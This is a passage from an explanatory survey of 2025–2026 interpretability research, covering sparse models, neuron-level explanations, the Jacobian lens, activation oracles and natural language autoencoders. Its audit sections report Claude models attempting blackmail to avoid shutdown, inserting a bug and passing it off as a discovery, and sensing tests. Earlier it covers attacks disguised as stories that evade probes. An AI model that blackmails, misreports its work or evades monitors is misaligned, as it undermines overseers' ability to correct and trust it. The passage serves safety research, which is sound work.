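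Deliberate evasion remained a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as stories to disguise them, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%. The probe also missed 26% of attacks that developed over several messages, about twice as many as Flash. But on a set of known jailbreaks, it missed only 2.4%, while Flash missed 8.7%. Kramár and colleagues didn't expect their methods to do much against attackers who adapt to the defence. They also tested only what users send to Gemini, not what it writes back.

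## Continued work toward complete reverse engineering at OpenAI and elsewhere

In November 2025, the month before Google DeepMind's team published its pragmatic strategy, OpenAI researchers explained, down to individual connections, how small language models perform a few simple tasks. They had trained these models to be easy to understand. In October 2026, Cammarata, who now works at Goodfire, argued that ordinary models are already mostly easy to understand if researchers study their neurons directly. If either approach works on large models, the teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind may have given up on ambitious reverse engineering too early.

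### Training models with few connections

Ordinary language models are dense, meaning that nearly all their weights are non-zero and each neuron connects to many others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models in which most weights were zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero.

Anthropic's team had tried and failed to train models without superposition by restricting how many neurons could fire at once, whereas Gao and colleagues mainly restricted the connections. The layers of a transformer pass information through the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads from and adds to. If a neuron can read and change only a few of those numbers, the model can't easily spread one concept across many of them.

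The models had a design similar to GPT-2's and learned to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the model and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else in the model frozen at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, equivalent to always giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers disabled only the circuit, the model did much worse at the task, so the rest of the model could not do it well without the circuit.

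### How a model closes a quotation

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. One of the models does this with a circuit of 12 nodes and nine connections. (A node here is a neuron or one of the numbers that layers pass to each other.)

An early layer computes two values from the opening quotation mark. One is positive for both single and double marks, so it works as a quote detector. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, when the model closes the quotation, an attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark and copies the second value from it.

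Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the head gives 90% of its attention to the opening mark, and that the second value is 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one. If the other words contribute nothing, the head outputs 1.8 for a double mark and −1.8 for a single one. A positive output makes a double mark more likely, and a negative output a single one.

This explanation needs no error nodes or features from a second network, but it covers only part of what these components do. The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the model uses nine of them to close quotations. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in the training data.

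A second circuit determines whether a list ends with one square bracket or two, depending on whether it is inside another list. The circuit detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the text so far, and produces two brackets if the average is high enough. If an opening bracket counts as 1 and everything else as 0, a nested list with two opening brackets in ten tokens averages 0.2, while a simple list with one averages 0.1. But if the nested list grows to 100 tokens with no more opening brackets, its average falls to 0.02, below that of the short simple list, so the circuit could wrongly produce one bracket.

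Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that very long lists would fool the model, and they did. The lists even fooled dense models of similar ability. The researchers could also make the model add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before a simple list. Correctly predicting mistakes on unusual inputs is good evidence for the explanation, and Olah had wanted to understand circuits partly to make such predictions.

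The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked out each one by hand in about a day. For the third, which tracks whether a variable contains text or a set, they found a plausible two-step method but couldn't cleanly separate it into parts that each had one meaning.

### The cost of sparse weights

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues expect better software to reduce this gap, but doubt that weight-sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones. They conclude that nobody will be able to use the method to train a frontier model or to explain the whole of an existing one.

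For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but less capable. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights is both easier to interpret and more capable, which suggests the method could scale. But the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

The result undermines one conclusion from Anthropic's early work, that training a model to avoid superposition doesn't give its neurons clear meanings, because at least on these tasks it can. Elhage and colleagues also worried that such a model would perform worse, and it did. Google DeepMind's team has so far been right that interpretable models aren't efficient enough to replace the most capable ones.

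Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with "bridges" that translate between the two models' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's value for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar test on when to write a colon had a weaker effect.

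The researchers suggested building a bridged model for one important subject, such as deception or refusals, instead of for everything a frontier model does. This would take much less compute. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so the explanation could miss some of what the original model does, as Anthropic's attribution graphs do.

OpenAI released the models, the circuits and its software for viewing them. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used one of the models to test whether single weights have meanings. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. The paper found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, unlike those in the dense models it tested. Since the zero weights need no explanation, this accounts for a large fraction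 of all the weights. Understanding a whole model would still require putting millions of these small explanations together.

### Leo Gao's case for ambitious interpretability

Leo Gao, who led the OpenAI work, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), a personal essay that does not necessarily represent OpenAI's team. He compared testing a model's behaviour to fixing a program by making it print a few values at a time. Each test reveals a little, and the overall picture can be misleading. A debugger lets programmers look inside the running program, and they often find that several of their assumptions were wrong. Gao thinks researchers will need something similar to tell whether a model is scheming, since a scheming model and an honest one could behave identically.

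Gao's other main argument is that future models will probably be very different from today's, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working. Google DeepMind's team had tried to deal with the same uncertainty by choosing better proxy tasks.

The essay also disputes the idea that ambitious research has no good way to measure progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that their explanations predict and measure how much worse the model performs. Gao said that every method currently scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker tests and make them stricter over time. They may have little reason to do the extra work, because a more rigorous result may look no more impressive than an old one.

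To show progress, Gao compared the new circuits with a well-known one from 2022, which used more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the neurons entirely. The new circuits explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new work, as Gao partly acknowledged, because the 2022 researchers were explaining an existing model, while OpenAI trained its models to be simple.

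Gao's next goal was an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018. What researchers learned from it might help them build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on. Sparse models could then be useful even if they never became efficient, provided large models reuse the patterns found in small ones. Gao and colleagues had only preliminary evidence for this, such as the finding that mostly the same words are hard for sparse and dense models to predict.

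One commenter replied that full understanding is impossible because an AI contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even answering one question perfectly would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the model invalidates the answer. Researchers could settle for approximate answers, but self-repair makes even those hard to get. The commenter also didn't see why anyone would call settling for them ambitious, but still wanted the research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different future systems.

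Another commenter gave a reason to prefer the ambitious approach even if it never reaches complete understanding. The commenter shared Amodei's and Nanda's worry that training against a probe teaches a model to evade it. With a deeper understanding, developers might be able to find the cause of the bad behaviour and fix that instead. This seems right in principle, but nobody has shown it in a capable model. Gao and colleagues themselves said capable models might do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

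### What Cammarata found in the old examples

The researchers who first studied InceptionV1 had hoped they wouldn't need to train special models. *Curve Detectors*, one of their early articles, argued that there would be a path to complete reverse engineering if every neuron was meaningful and neurons formed meaningful circuits. Superposition seemed to block that path, but in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the evidence for superposition was misread.

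One piece of evidence was a circuit that Cammarata and Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into several neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" in spare capacity, for later neurons to recover. Cammarata has now found that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons. This was the only such circuit they published, and Cammarata knows of no other.

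Another was the last layer of InceptionV1, where almost no neurons had a clear meaning. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, which weak interpretability tools made look worse. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with ordinary design improvements that researchers have made since, and found that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

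Cammarata then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest networks covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a larger one might have several neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks use superposition when they run out of neurons, the smallest ones should instead have combined the most unrelated things.

The essay offers another explanation for many strange neurons, "recursive generalization", in which a neuron gradually comes to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letter sequence "iy", then took on "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the final examples could easily think they were unrelated.

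The essay doesn't undermine the finding that Elhage and colleagues' toy networks used superposition. But as *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* notes, Elhage and colleagues said their best evidence that the toys resembled real networks was that the toys matched observations of polysemantic neurons. If those neurons have another cause, there is less reason to think real networks work like the toys. The essay's most important challenge to the 2022–2023 plan is therefore to the idea that researchers had to solve superposition before they could study a network properly.

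There is some evidence against treating neurons as the natural units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the main directions along which activations vary gave more complete and understandable explanations than neurons did. This may be compatible with Cammarata's view that newer designs have made networks easier to interpret, but it suggests that how well neurons work as units depends on the network.

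Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that the residual stream has much more need for compression, and that overlapping features everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors also cites a method from Goodfire that splits a network's neuron blocks into simpler parts and finds fewer active parts than there are neurons. If this view is correct, researchers can read neurons directly, but the signals that pass between layers still overlap. A probe for deception on the residual stream could then respond to unrelated features, as Elhage and colleagues warned.

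### Neurons in large language models

Cammarata's claims about language models rest on preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with public weights. A neuron in a modern language model can have a positive or a negative value, and Cammarata counts each sign, or "pole", separately. Roughly 90% of poles had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% were not yet understood. A 2023 OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

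These figures depend on how researchers count. A neuron could have two unrelated functions, one for each sign, and still count as two clean poles. The figures also depend on how much weight researchers give to weak activations. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata warns against relying on the exact percentages and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

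Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found that neurons were more useful than expected. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they traced circuits made of ordinary neurons and found them as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features. If neurons work as well as features, researchers can avoid training an autoencoder and the errors it makes in reconstructing the model's activations. They would also avoid a weakness of Anthropic's attribution graphs, which rely on a replacement model that can reach the right answer by a different method from the original model's.

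### How Goodfire tested its descriptions of neurons

A plausible description is weak evidence that a neuron means anything. Neuroscientists once put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "activity" that seemed to relate to the people's emotions, because they deliberately did not correct for the number of comparisons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) points out that probes, autoencoders and other common methods can also produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

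Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), therefore tested whether its descriptions of neurons could predict anything. The study used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many separate groups of neurons and sends each token to only a few of them. AI agents ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote a short description of each.

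| Test | What a model had to do with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Tell passages where the neuron fires from random text | 95% correct |
| Simulation | Predict the neuron's value at each token | Recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron |
| Input synthesis | Write text that makes the neuron fire | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

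For the simulation test, suppose that removing a neuron worsens the model's predictions by 100 units and that the best possible substitute could undo 80 of them. If the values predicted from the description undo about 58, the score is 73%. The test is demanding because the description has to capture both when the neuron fires and how strongly, but the test applies only to strong activations.

The synthesis result is also impressive, because a description based on an accidental pattern in the examples probably wouldn't produce record activations on new text. Detection is much easier, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron. A score of 95% could also mean many false alarms. If a neuron fires in 100 of 10,000 passages, a detector that is 95% accurate on both firing and non-firing passages would find 95 of the 100 and wrongly flag 495 others.

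Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier neurons made each neuron fire and which later ones used its output. They grouped these small circuits into "modes", the different jobs a neuron does. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. But some were genuinely polysemantic, and some of the extra modes were rare, such as a tornado mode in a neuron mainly for Colorado.

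A description that mentions only Colorado will be right nearly all the time, but the kind of claim Olah wanted to make must also cover the tornadoes. The study weakens the premise that neurons are too confusing to study directly, but the problem of rare features remains almost as difficult as before.

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) asked which texts the researchers had used. Because one purpose of interpretability is to anticipate what a model will do in a new situation, the reply proposed testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, nonsense and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. Anthropic's circuit tracing had failed on this kind of input when a user scrambled the spelling of a harmful request. The reply also suggested checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour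 better than reading the prompt does.

### How many neurons a model needs at once

Tigges and colleagues found that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen expert groups increased the model's loss by only 2.9%. If only 7.8% of these neurons matter for each token, explaining what the model does should be much easier.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, ran a similar test on 23 models with public weights, measuring how many neurons each had to keep to stay within the same 2.9% increase. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them:

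| Family of dense models | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The smallest Gemma 3 model has about 37,000 neurons and needs 37.9% of them, while the largest has about 1.3 million and needs 21.5%. The number matters more than the share for someone trying to explain an answer completely, because even if every neuron had a perfect one-line description, explaining a single token in the largest model would involve 286,000 neurons.

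Goodfire's figure also leaves out a shared group of neurons that is always on. When inneratom-ai included this group, it found that the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, although 12% would be enough if researchers ranked all the neurons together. These results concern sparsity, so they don't contradict Cammarata's claim that most neurons have one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

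The 2.9% increase in loss is also an average over ordinary text. The weak activations, like the small unexplained errors in Gross and colleagues' proofs, could matter much more in unusual cases.

### What neurons add to a model's output

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what a neuron does when it fires, whereas most of the early work on neurons looked at the texts that make them fire. Shone and Dunlap did the work in the Anthropic Fellows Program and published it on November 23, 2026, ten days before Anthropic's interpretability team announced its change of priorities.

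Each neuron adds a fixed output vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. To find out what a vector represents, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates directions in a model's activations into words. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on prompts about password cracking and on prompts about the Gospels. In both cases it adds "John", for the program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires didn't mention the name.

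In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is evidence against a strong version of the superposition hypothesis, in which most neurons' outputs would be arbitrary mixtures. A neuron can still contribute to different things on different occasions, so the result doesn't mean that 99% of neurons have one meaning.

Shone and Dunlap also addressed two other reasons for avoiding neurons. The first was that researchers thought the same concept might look different in each layer. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. The second was that facts might be spread over many neurons. They do seem to be, since researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact,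 so researchers can still make sense of them.

In the second paper, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful for safety. They had a Claude agent or a simple search pick neurons that seemed relevant, without training on labelled examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but less well than trained classifiers. A company that already has labelled data would therefore do better with a probe, as in Google DeepMind's tests of autoencoders. The results were better for steering, where the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods and needed no extra training.

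The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, in models that researchers had deliberately altered. The auditor compared each neuron in the altered model with the same neuron in the original. This comparison is harder with autoencoders, because features learned separately for two models don't automatically correspond.

Shone and Dunlap then examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, and some of the most effective appeared to work like a backdoor. Nanda had warned about a similar mistake with the model that seemed to have forgotten where the Eiffel Tower was. In the cybersecurity case, researchers could use the neurons to see how the training had suppressed the answers, even without a complete account of the model.

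## Anthropic's 2026 methods for reading reasoning that a model does not write down

Researchers who break a network into neurons or features still have to work out what each part means. Anthropic wrote in *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, that sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs "don't speak for themselves". That year, its interpretability team published two tools that turn activations directly into words. Natural language autoencoders, published in May, use a second model to describe activations, much as earlier models called activation oracles answer questions about them. The Jacobian lens, published in July, uses a much simpler calculation to produce a ranked list of words. With either tool, researchers can sometimes see a reasoning step that the model leaves out of both its answer and its chain of thought.

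### How the Jacobian lens produces a list of words

The final activations of a language model are easy to put into words because the model multiplies them by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, to score every token it could write next. Activations in earlier layers aren't yet in a form suited to this matrix. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found a way to estimate what these earlier activations would tend to make the model say.

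The researchers calculated how much each number in the final layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly. A table of such derivatives is a Jacobian. If h(ℓ, t) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, the lens for that layer is:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over many prompts, all tokens t, and all t′ from t onward

The later tokens count because a model may use a concept many words after first representing it. The average covers 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each.

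Without averaging, the derivative would reflect both a concept and how the model is using it in a particular text. In a question about how many legs a spider has, strengthening the "spider" direction might mostly make "8" more likely. But across many different texts, the word it most consistently makes more likely should be "spider".

To read an activation h, researchers multiply it by J(ℓ) and then apply the model's own final steps, where W is the unembedding matrix:

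word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ)h))

Suppose a tiny invented model has h equal to (1, 2) and J(ℓ) with rows (0.5, 1) and (1, 0). The product J(ℓ)h is (2.5, 1). If the unembedding matrix has rows (2, 0) for "spider", (1, 1) for "web" and (−1, 1) for "bread", and we ignore the rescaling step, the scores are 5, 3.5 and −1.5, so the list begins with "spider" and "web".

An older method, the logit lens, leaves out the Jacobian and treats every layer as if it were the last. It works well late in a network but produces mostly noise in earlier layers. Gurnee and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of prompts where they knew which unspoken concept the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens found the concept more reliably in all six, but little of its output made sense in the first third of the layers.

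### What Claude can report, control and reason with

Usually only about 25 of the lens's directions are active at once. The J-space component of an activation is the part that the researchers can build from a few of these directions. This component never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, but it had a disproportionate effect on what Claude could report and work out.

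These experiments draw on global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, the brain's specialised processes mostly work separately, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that they can all read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that works similarly, and took no position on whether Claude has experiences. Anthropic also published outside commentary on the paper from experts including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory.

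In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the lens's list just before the model answered. When the researchers swapped the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions, its answer was "Rugby".

To test reasoning, Anthropic's researchers used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping "spider" for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, the swap produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer, so the model seems to have used the concept before it had the answer. This is evidence against the concern that the swap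 worked because the "spider" direction already contained some of the answer "8".

A direction outside the J-space might have worked just as well. The researchers therefore measured each concept's direction without using the lens, split it into a J-space part and everything else, and repeated the swaps with each part:

| Test | J-space part | Everything else | Everything else, with the J-space held fixed |
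|---|---|---|---|
| Report: the new concept enters the model's top five answers | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Reasoning: the model gives the answer that fits the new concept | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the report test, the J-space part accounted for only 6–7% of the variance of a typical concept's direction. The last column suggests that the rest of the direction has its effect mostly by putting the concept back into the J-space in later layers.

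The evidence for control is weaker. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, "orange" topped the list at several layers. When it had to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, "nine" appeared and then "seven". But in the fruit and arithmetic tasks, just mentioning the subject in the prompt worked almost as well as telling the model to focus on it. The subject also appeared in the J-space about as often when the model was told not to think about it as when the prompt only mentioned it. Calling the subject irrelevant reduced its presence well below that level, which is better evidence of control.

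Much of what Claude does seems not to need the J-space. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its J-space. When asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model then named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

When Anthropic's researchers removed the ten most active lens directions at each token, across a wide band of layers, the model could still classify sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Removing the directions also reduced its scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, to well below Haiku 4.5's, so Anthropic oversimplified when it wrote in its summary that the J-space isn't involved in recalling simple facts.

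### What the lens found in audits

In a test that Anthropic has used on several models, an AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. As Sonnet 4.5 read the emails, the lens's lists included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for about 30 words like "fake" and "fictional", the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs.

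As with the steering in Anthropic's earlier audit of Sonnet 4.5, the 13 cases don't show how often the model would misbehave in real use. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on the grounds that blackmail is wrong.

In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some code, then decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens's list included "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word related to deception.

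Gurnee and colleagues also tried changing the J-space through training. They interrupted Haiku 4.5 in the middle of tasks, asked it to reflect, and trained it to answer with ethical principles. In later tests without interruptions, its average dishonesty score when reporting on invented bugs fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the score back to 0.22. This is good evidence that the directions affect behaviour, since the researchers hadn't trained the model on the reports.

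### The J++ lens and the limits of single words

The original lens averages derivatives across all token positions with equal weight, but the derivatives at some positions are very noisy. Suppose one derivative is about 1 at 90 positions and −15 at ten noisy ones. The average is −0.6, so the lens would get the sign of the effect wrong.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey corrected this in October 2026 with the J++ lens. They sorted the activations at each layer into clusters, calculated a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combined the Jacobians using learned weights. In practice, the weights mostly discard the clusters that produce poor lists. They also traced effects back through the layers differently, using a method from another variant, the R-lens, and filtered out spurious words. The J++ lens found the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than either of the other lenses,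 and it still needs only one matrix per layer.

The lens doesn't solve the problem that many concepts have no single-token name. In the blackmail test, it could show only "black", which a reader had to recognise as the start of a longer word. Gurnee and colleagues built an extension with directions for about 12,700 whole words, including "blackmail", but it sometimes skipped the intermediate steps and showed the final answer too early. A list of words also doesn't show how the words relate. "User", "Russian" and "English" could mean that the user is a Russian writing in English or wants a translation.

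### Activation oracles

An activation oracle can express such relations. It is a language model that researchers fine-tune to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) extended an earlier method, LatentQA, by training on more varied data.

Training the oracle requires questions with known answers. In an example from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), a user tells an assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response. Researchers record activations from the conversation and train the oracle to answer a question about how the assistant engages the user. They know the answer from the user's instruction. Karvonen and colleagues added classification tasks and a task that doesn't require anyone to write answers, in which the oracle predicts the words before or after the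 activations.

The researchers then tested oracles on problems very different from the training data. For one test, they fine-tuned a model to play Taboo by giving hints about the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle identified both the model's aim and the secret word. Even narrowly trained oracles often worked on unfamiliar problems, and adding more kinds of training data consistently improved them.

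However, an oracle can answer correctly without reading the model's thoughts. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes how an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and use that text to answer. In the Taboo test, an oracle might recover the hints and guess "tree" from them, as a human player would. The paper proposes using better conversational data and activations from several layers and tokens. According to the paper, though, the largest gains will probably come from a better unsupervised training task.

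Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found other problems when they trained their own oracles. Rewording a question could change the scores by about 10%. In a test involving a question about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident, made-up explanation about something unrelated, how memorable a brand name was. Their oracles used a single narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse.

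### How natural language autoencoders learn to describe activations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA is trained to compress an activation and rebuild it, but the compressed version is English text. NLAs need neither questions nor correct answers.

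An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation, h, and writes an explanation of fewer than 500 tokens. The reconstructor sees only the explanation and produces an estimate, ĥ. Training reduces the squared error:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when its explanation leads to a smaller error.

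This formula does not require the explanation to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first trained the verbaliser to summarise the text leading up to each activation, using examples from Claude Opus 4.5, and then penalised it for moving too far from its earlier way of writing. Some early runs without the summary training had degenerated into garbled text even as the reconstructions improved.

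The finished NLAs accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The researchers could also test an explanation by editing it. In one prompt, Opus 4.6 could see a formula that rewarded even numbers, and it answered 42 when a user asked for a random odd number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference between the results as a steering vector. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit mentioned no particular number, so the vector must have done more than promote a word from the new text.

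### What NLAs found in audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in other languages. It replied in Russian to one that mentioned vodka. NLA explanations described the user as Russian even before the word "vodka", and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. It's hard to think of a question that would have gotten the same clue from an activation oracle.

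Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also returned to Anthropic's auditing game, where semantic search of the training data had done surprisingly well. An auditing agent with an NLA could find the cause of the model's behaviour without access to that data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. The comparison slightly favoured the NLA, which began as a copy of the altered model and so already had some implicit knowledge of the documents behind the hidden objective. The result also depended on the layer, since an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through the model described individual biases but not the objective that connected them. When the agent could search just the pretraining data, it found the documents almost immediately and gained nothing from the NLA.

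### Invented explanations

NLAs regularly describe things that aren't there. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one wrongly described the text as mentioning a particular chronicle. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as the explanations became more informative in other ways.

One would expect this from the training signal. The name of a Korean chronicle can help the reconstructor produce an activation typical of Korean history, whether or not the passage mentions that chronicle. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, removing true claims damaged the reconstruction more on average than removing false ones. But removing false claims on a related subject did more damage than removing unrelated false claims, and the differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

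Broad themes in the explanations were correct more often than details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the explanations for repeated themes and then look for other evidence. They worked out these rules by checking claims about the text against the text itself. Nobody can check a claim such as "the model suspects a test" that way, so the rules may not hold for claims about what a model is thinking.

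To test that claim, the researchers changed the conditions and checked whether the explanations changed as expected. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the explanation of any of 50 sampled tokens referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts showed awareness on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Opus 4.6 never mentioned a test. In ordinary programming sessions the rate was 4%, which came from two conversations about designing evaluations. Steering the model toward or away from awareness raised or lowered the rate as expected, and rewriting prompts to seem more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged.

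This is fairly good evidence that the explanations correspond to something real, but the percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes it is in a test. On the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected awareness less often than the model openly stated it.

### Comparing the lens with a describing model

| | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
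| Output | A ranked list of tokens | An answer to a question | A short description |
| Training | None for the original version | One model, on known answers | Two models, on reconstruction |
| Useful check | Swap two directions | Ask about cases with known answers | Edit the description and steer |
| Typical error | Misses concepts without a one-token name | Guesses from the question or the text | Adds plausible details |

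The lens is much less prone to fabrication than an NLA because it applies a fixed calculation and doesn't compose an explanation, though people can still read too much into the list of words it produces. The lens also takes little enough compute to run on large numbers of transcripts, whereas an NLA has to generate a paragraph for every activation.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with an NLA by giving each to an auditing agent, which had to judge 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was thinking in six transcripts. The agent did about as well with the lens as with the NLA on four of the six. It did much worse with the lens on the Russian reply, scoring 6.0 out of 10 against 9.9, partly because the lens showed nothing specifically Russian before "vodka". But the answer key came from the earlier NLA study, so if the NLA's early sign of Russian was false, the agent would have lost marks for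 a correct answer. The faulty training data supports the NLA's general account, but doesn't show at which word the model began to treat the user as Russian.

Agreement between the methods is more convincing, since they are likely to make different mistakes. At some of the points where Opus 4.6 began a turn, an NLA flagged awareness of a test. A simple score based on the lens words "fictional" and "simulation" was higher at a flagged point than at an unflagged one about 85% of the time.

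Neither method explains how a model computes what it represents. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21", "42" and "49" appeared in its J-space in that order, along with "doubled". Replacing "doubled" with "tripled" in the J-space changed the answer to 70, which is correct for tripling. Replacing 4 or 17 there had almost no effect, so the model seems to have done the first addition outside the J-space. When the researchers built an attribution graph from lens directions, most of the influence on the answer passed through the part of the activations that those directions didn't capture. An NLA might describe the 21 in a full sentence, but it reads one layer at a time and doesn't identify the weights that did the addition.

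This gap matters for safety because well-practised behaviour may bypass the J-space, as writing fluent Spanish did. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a harmful behaviour could also bypass it if training has reinforced that behaviour often enough, and they don't claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch it.

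## Anthropic's December 2026 change of priorities

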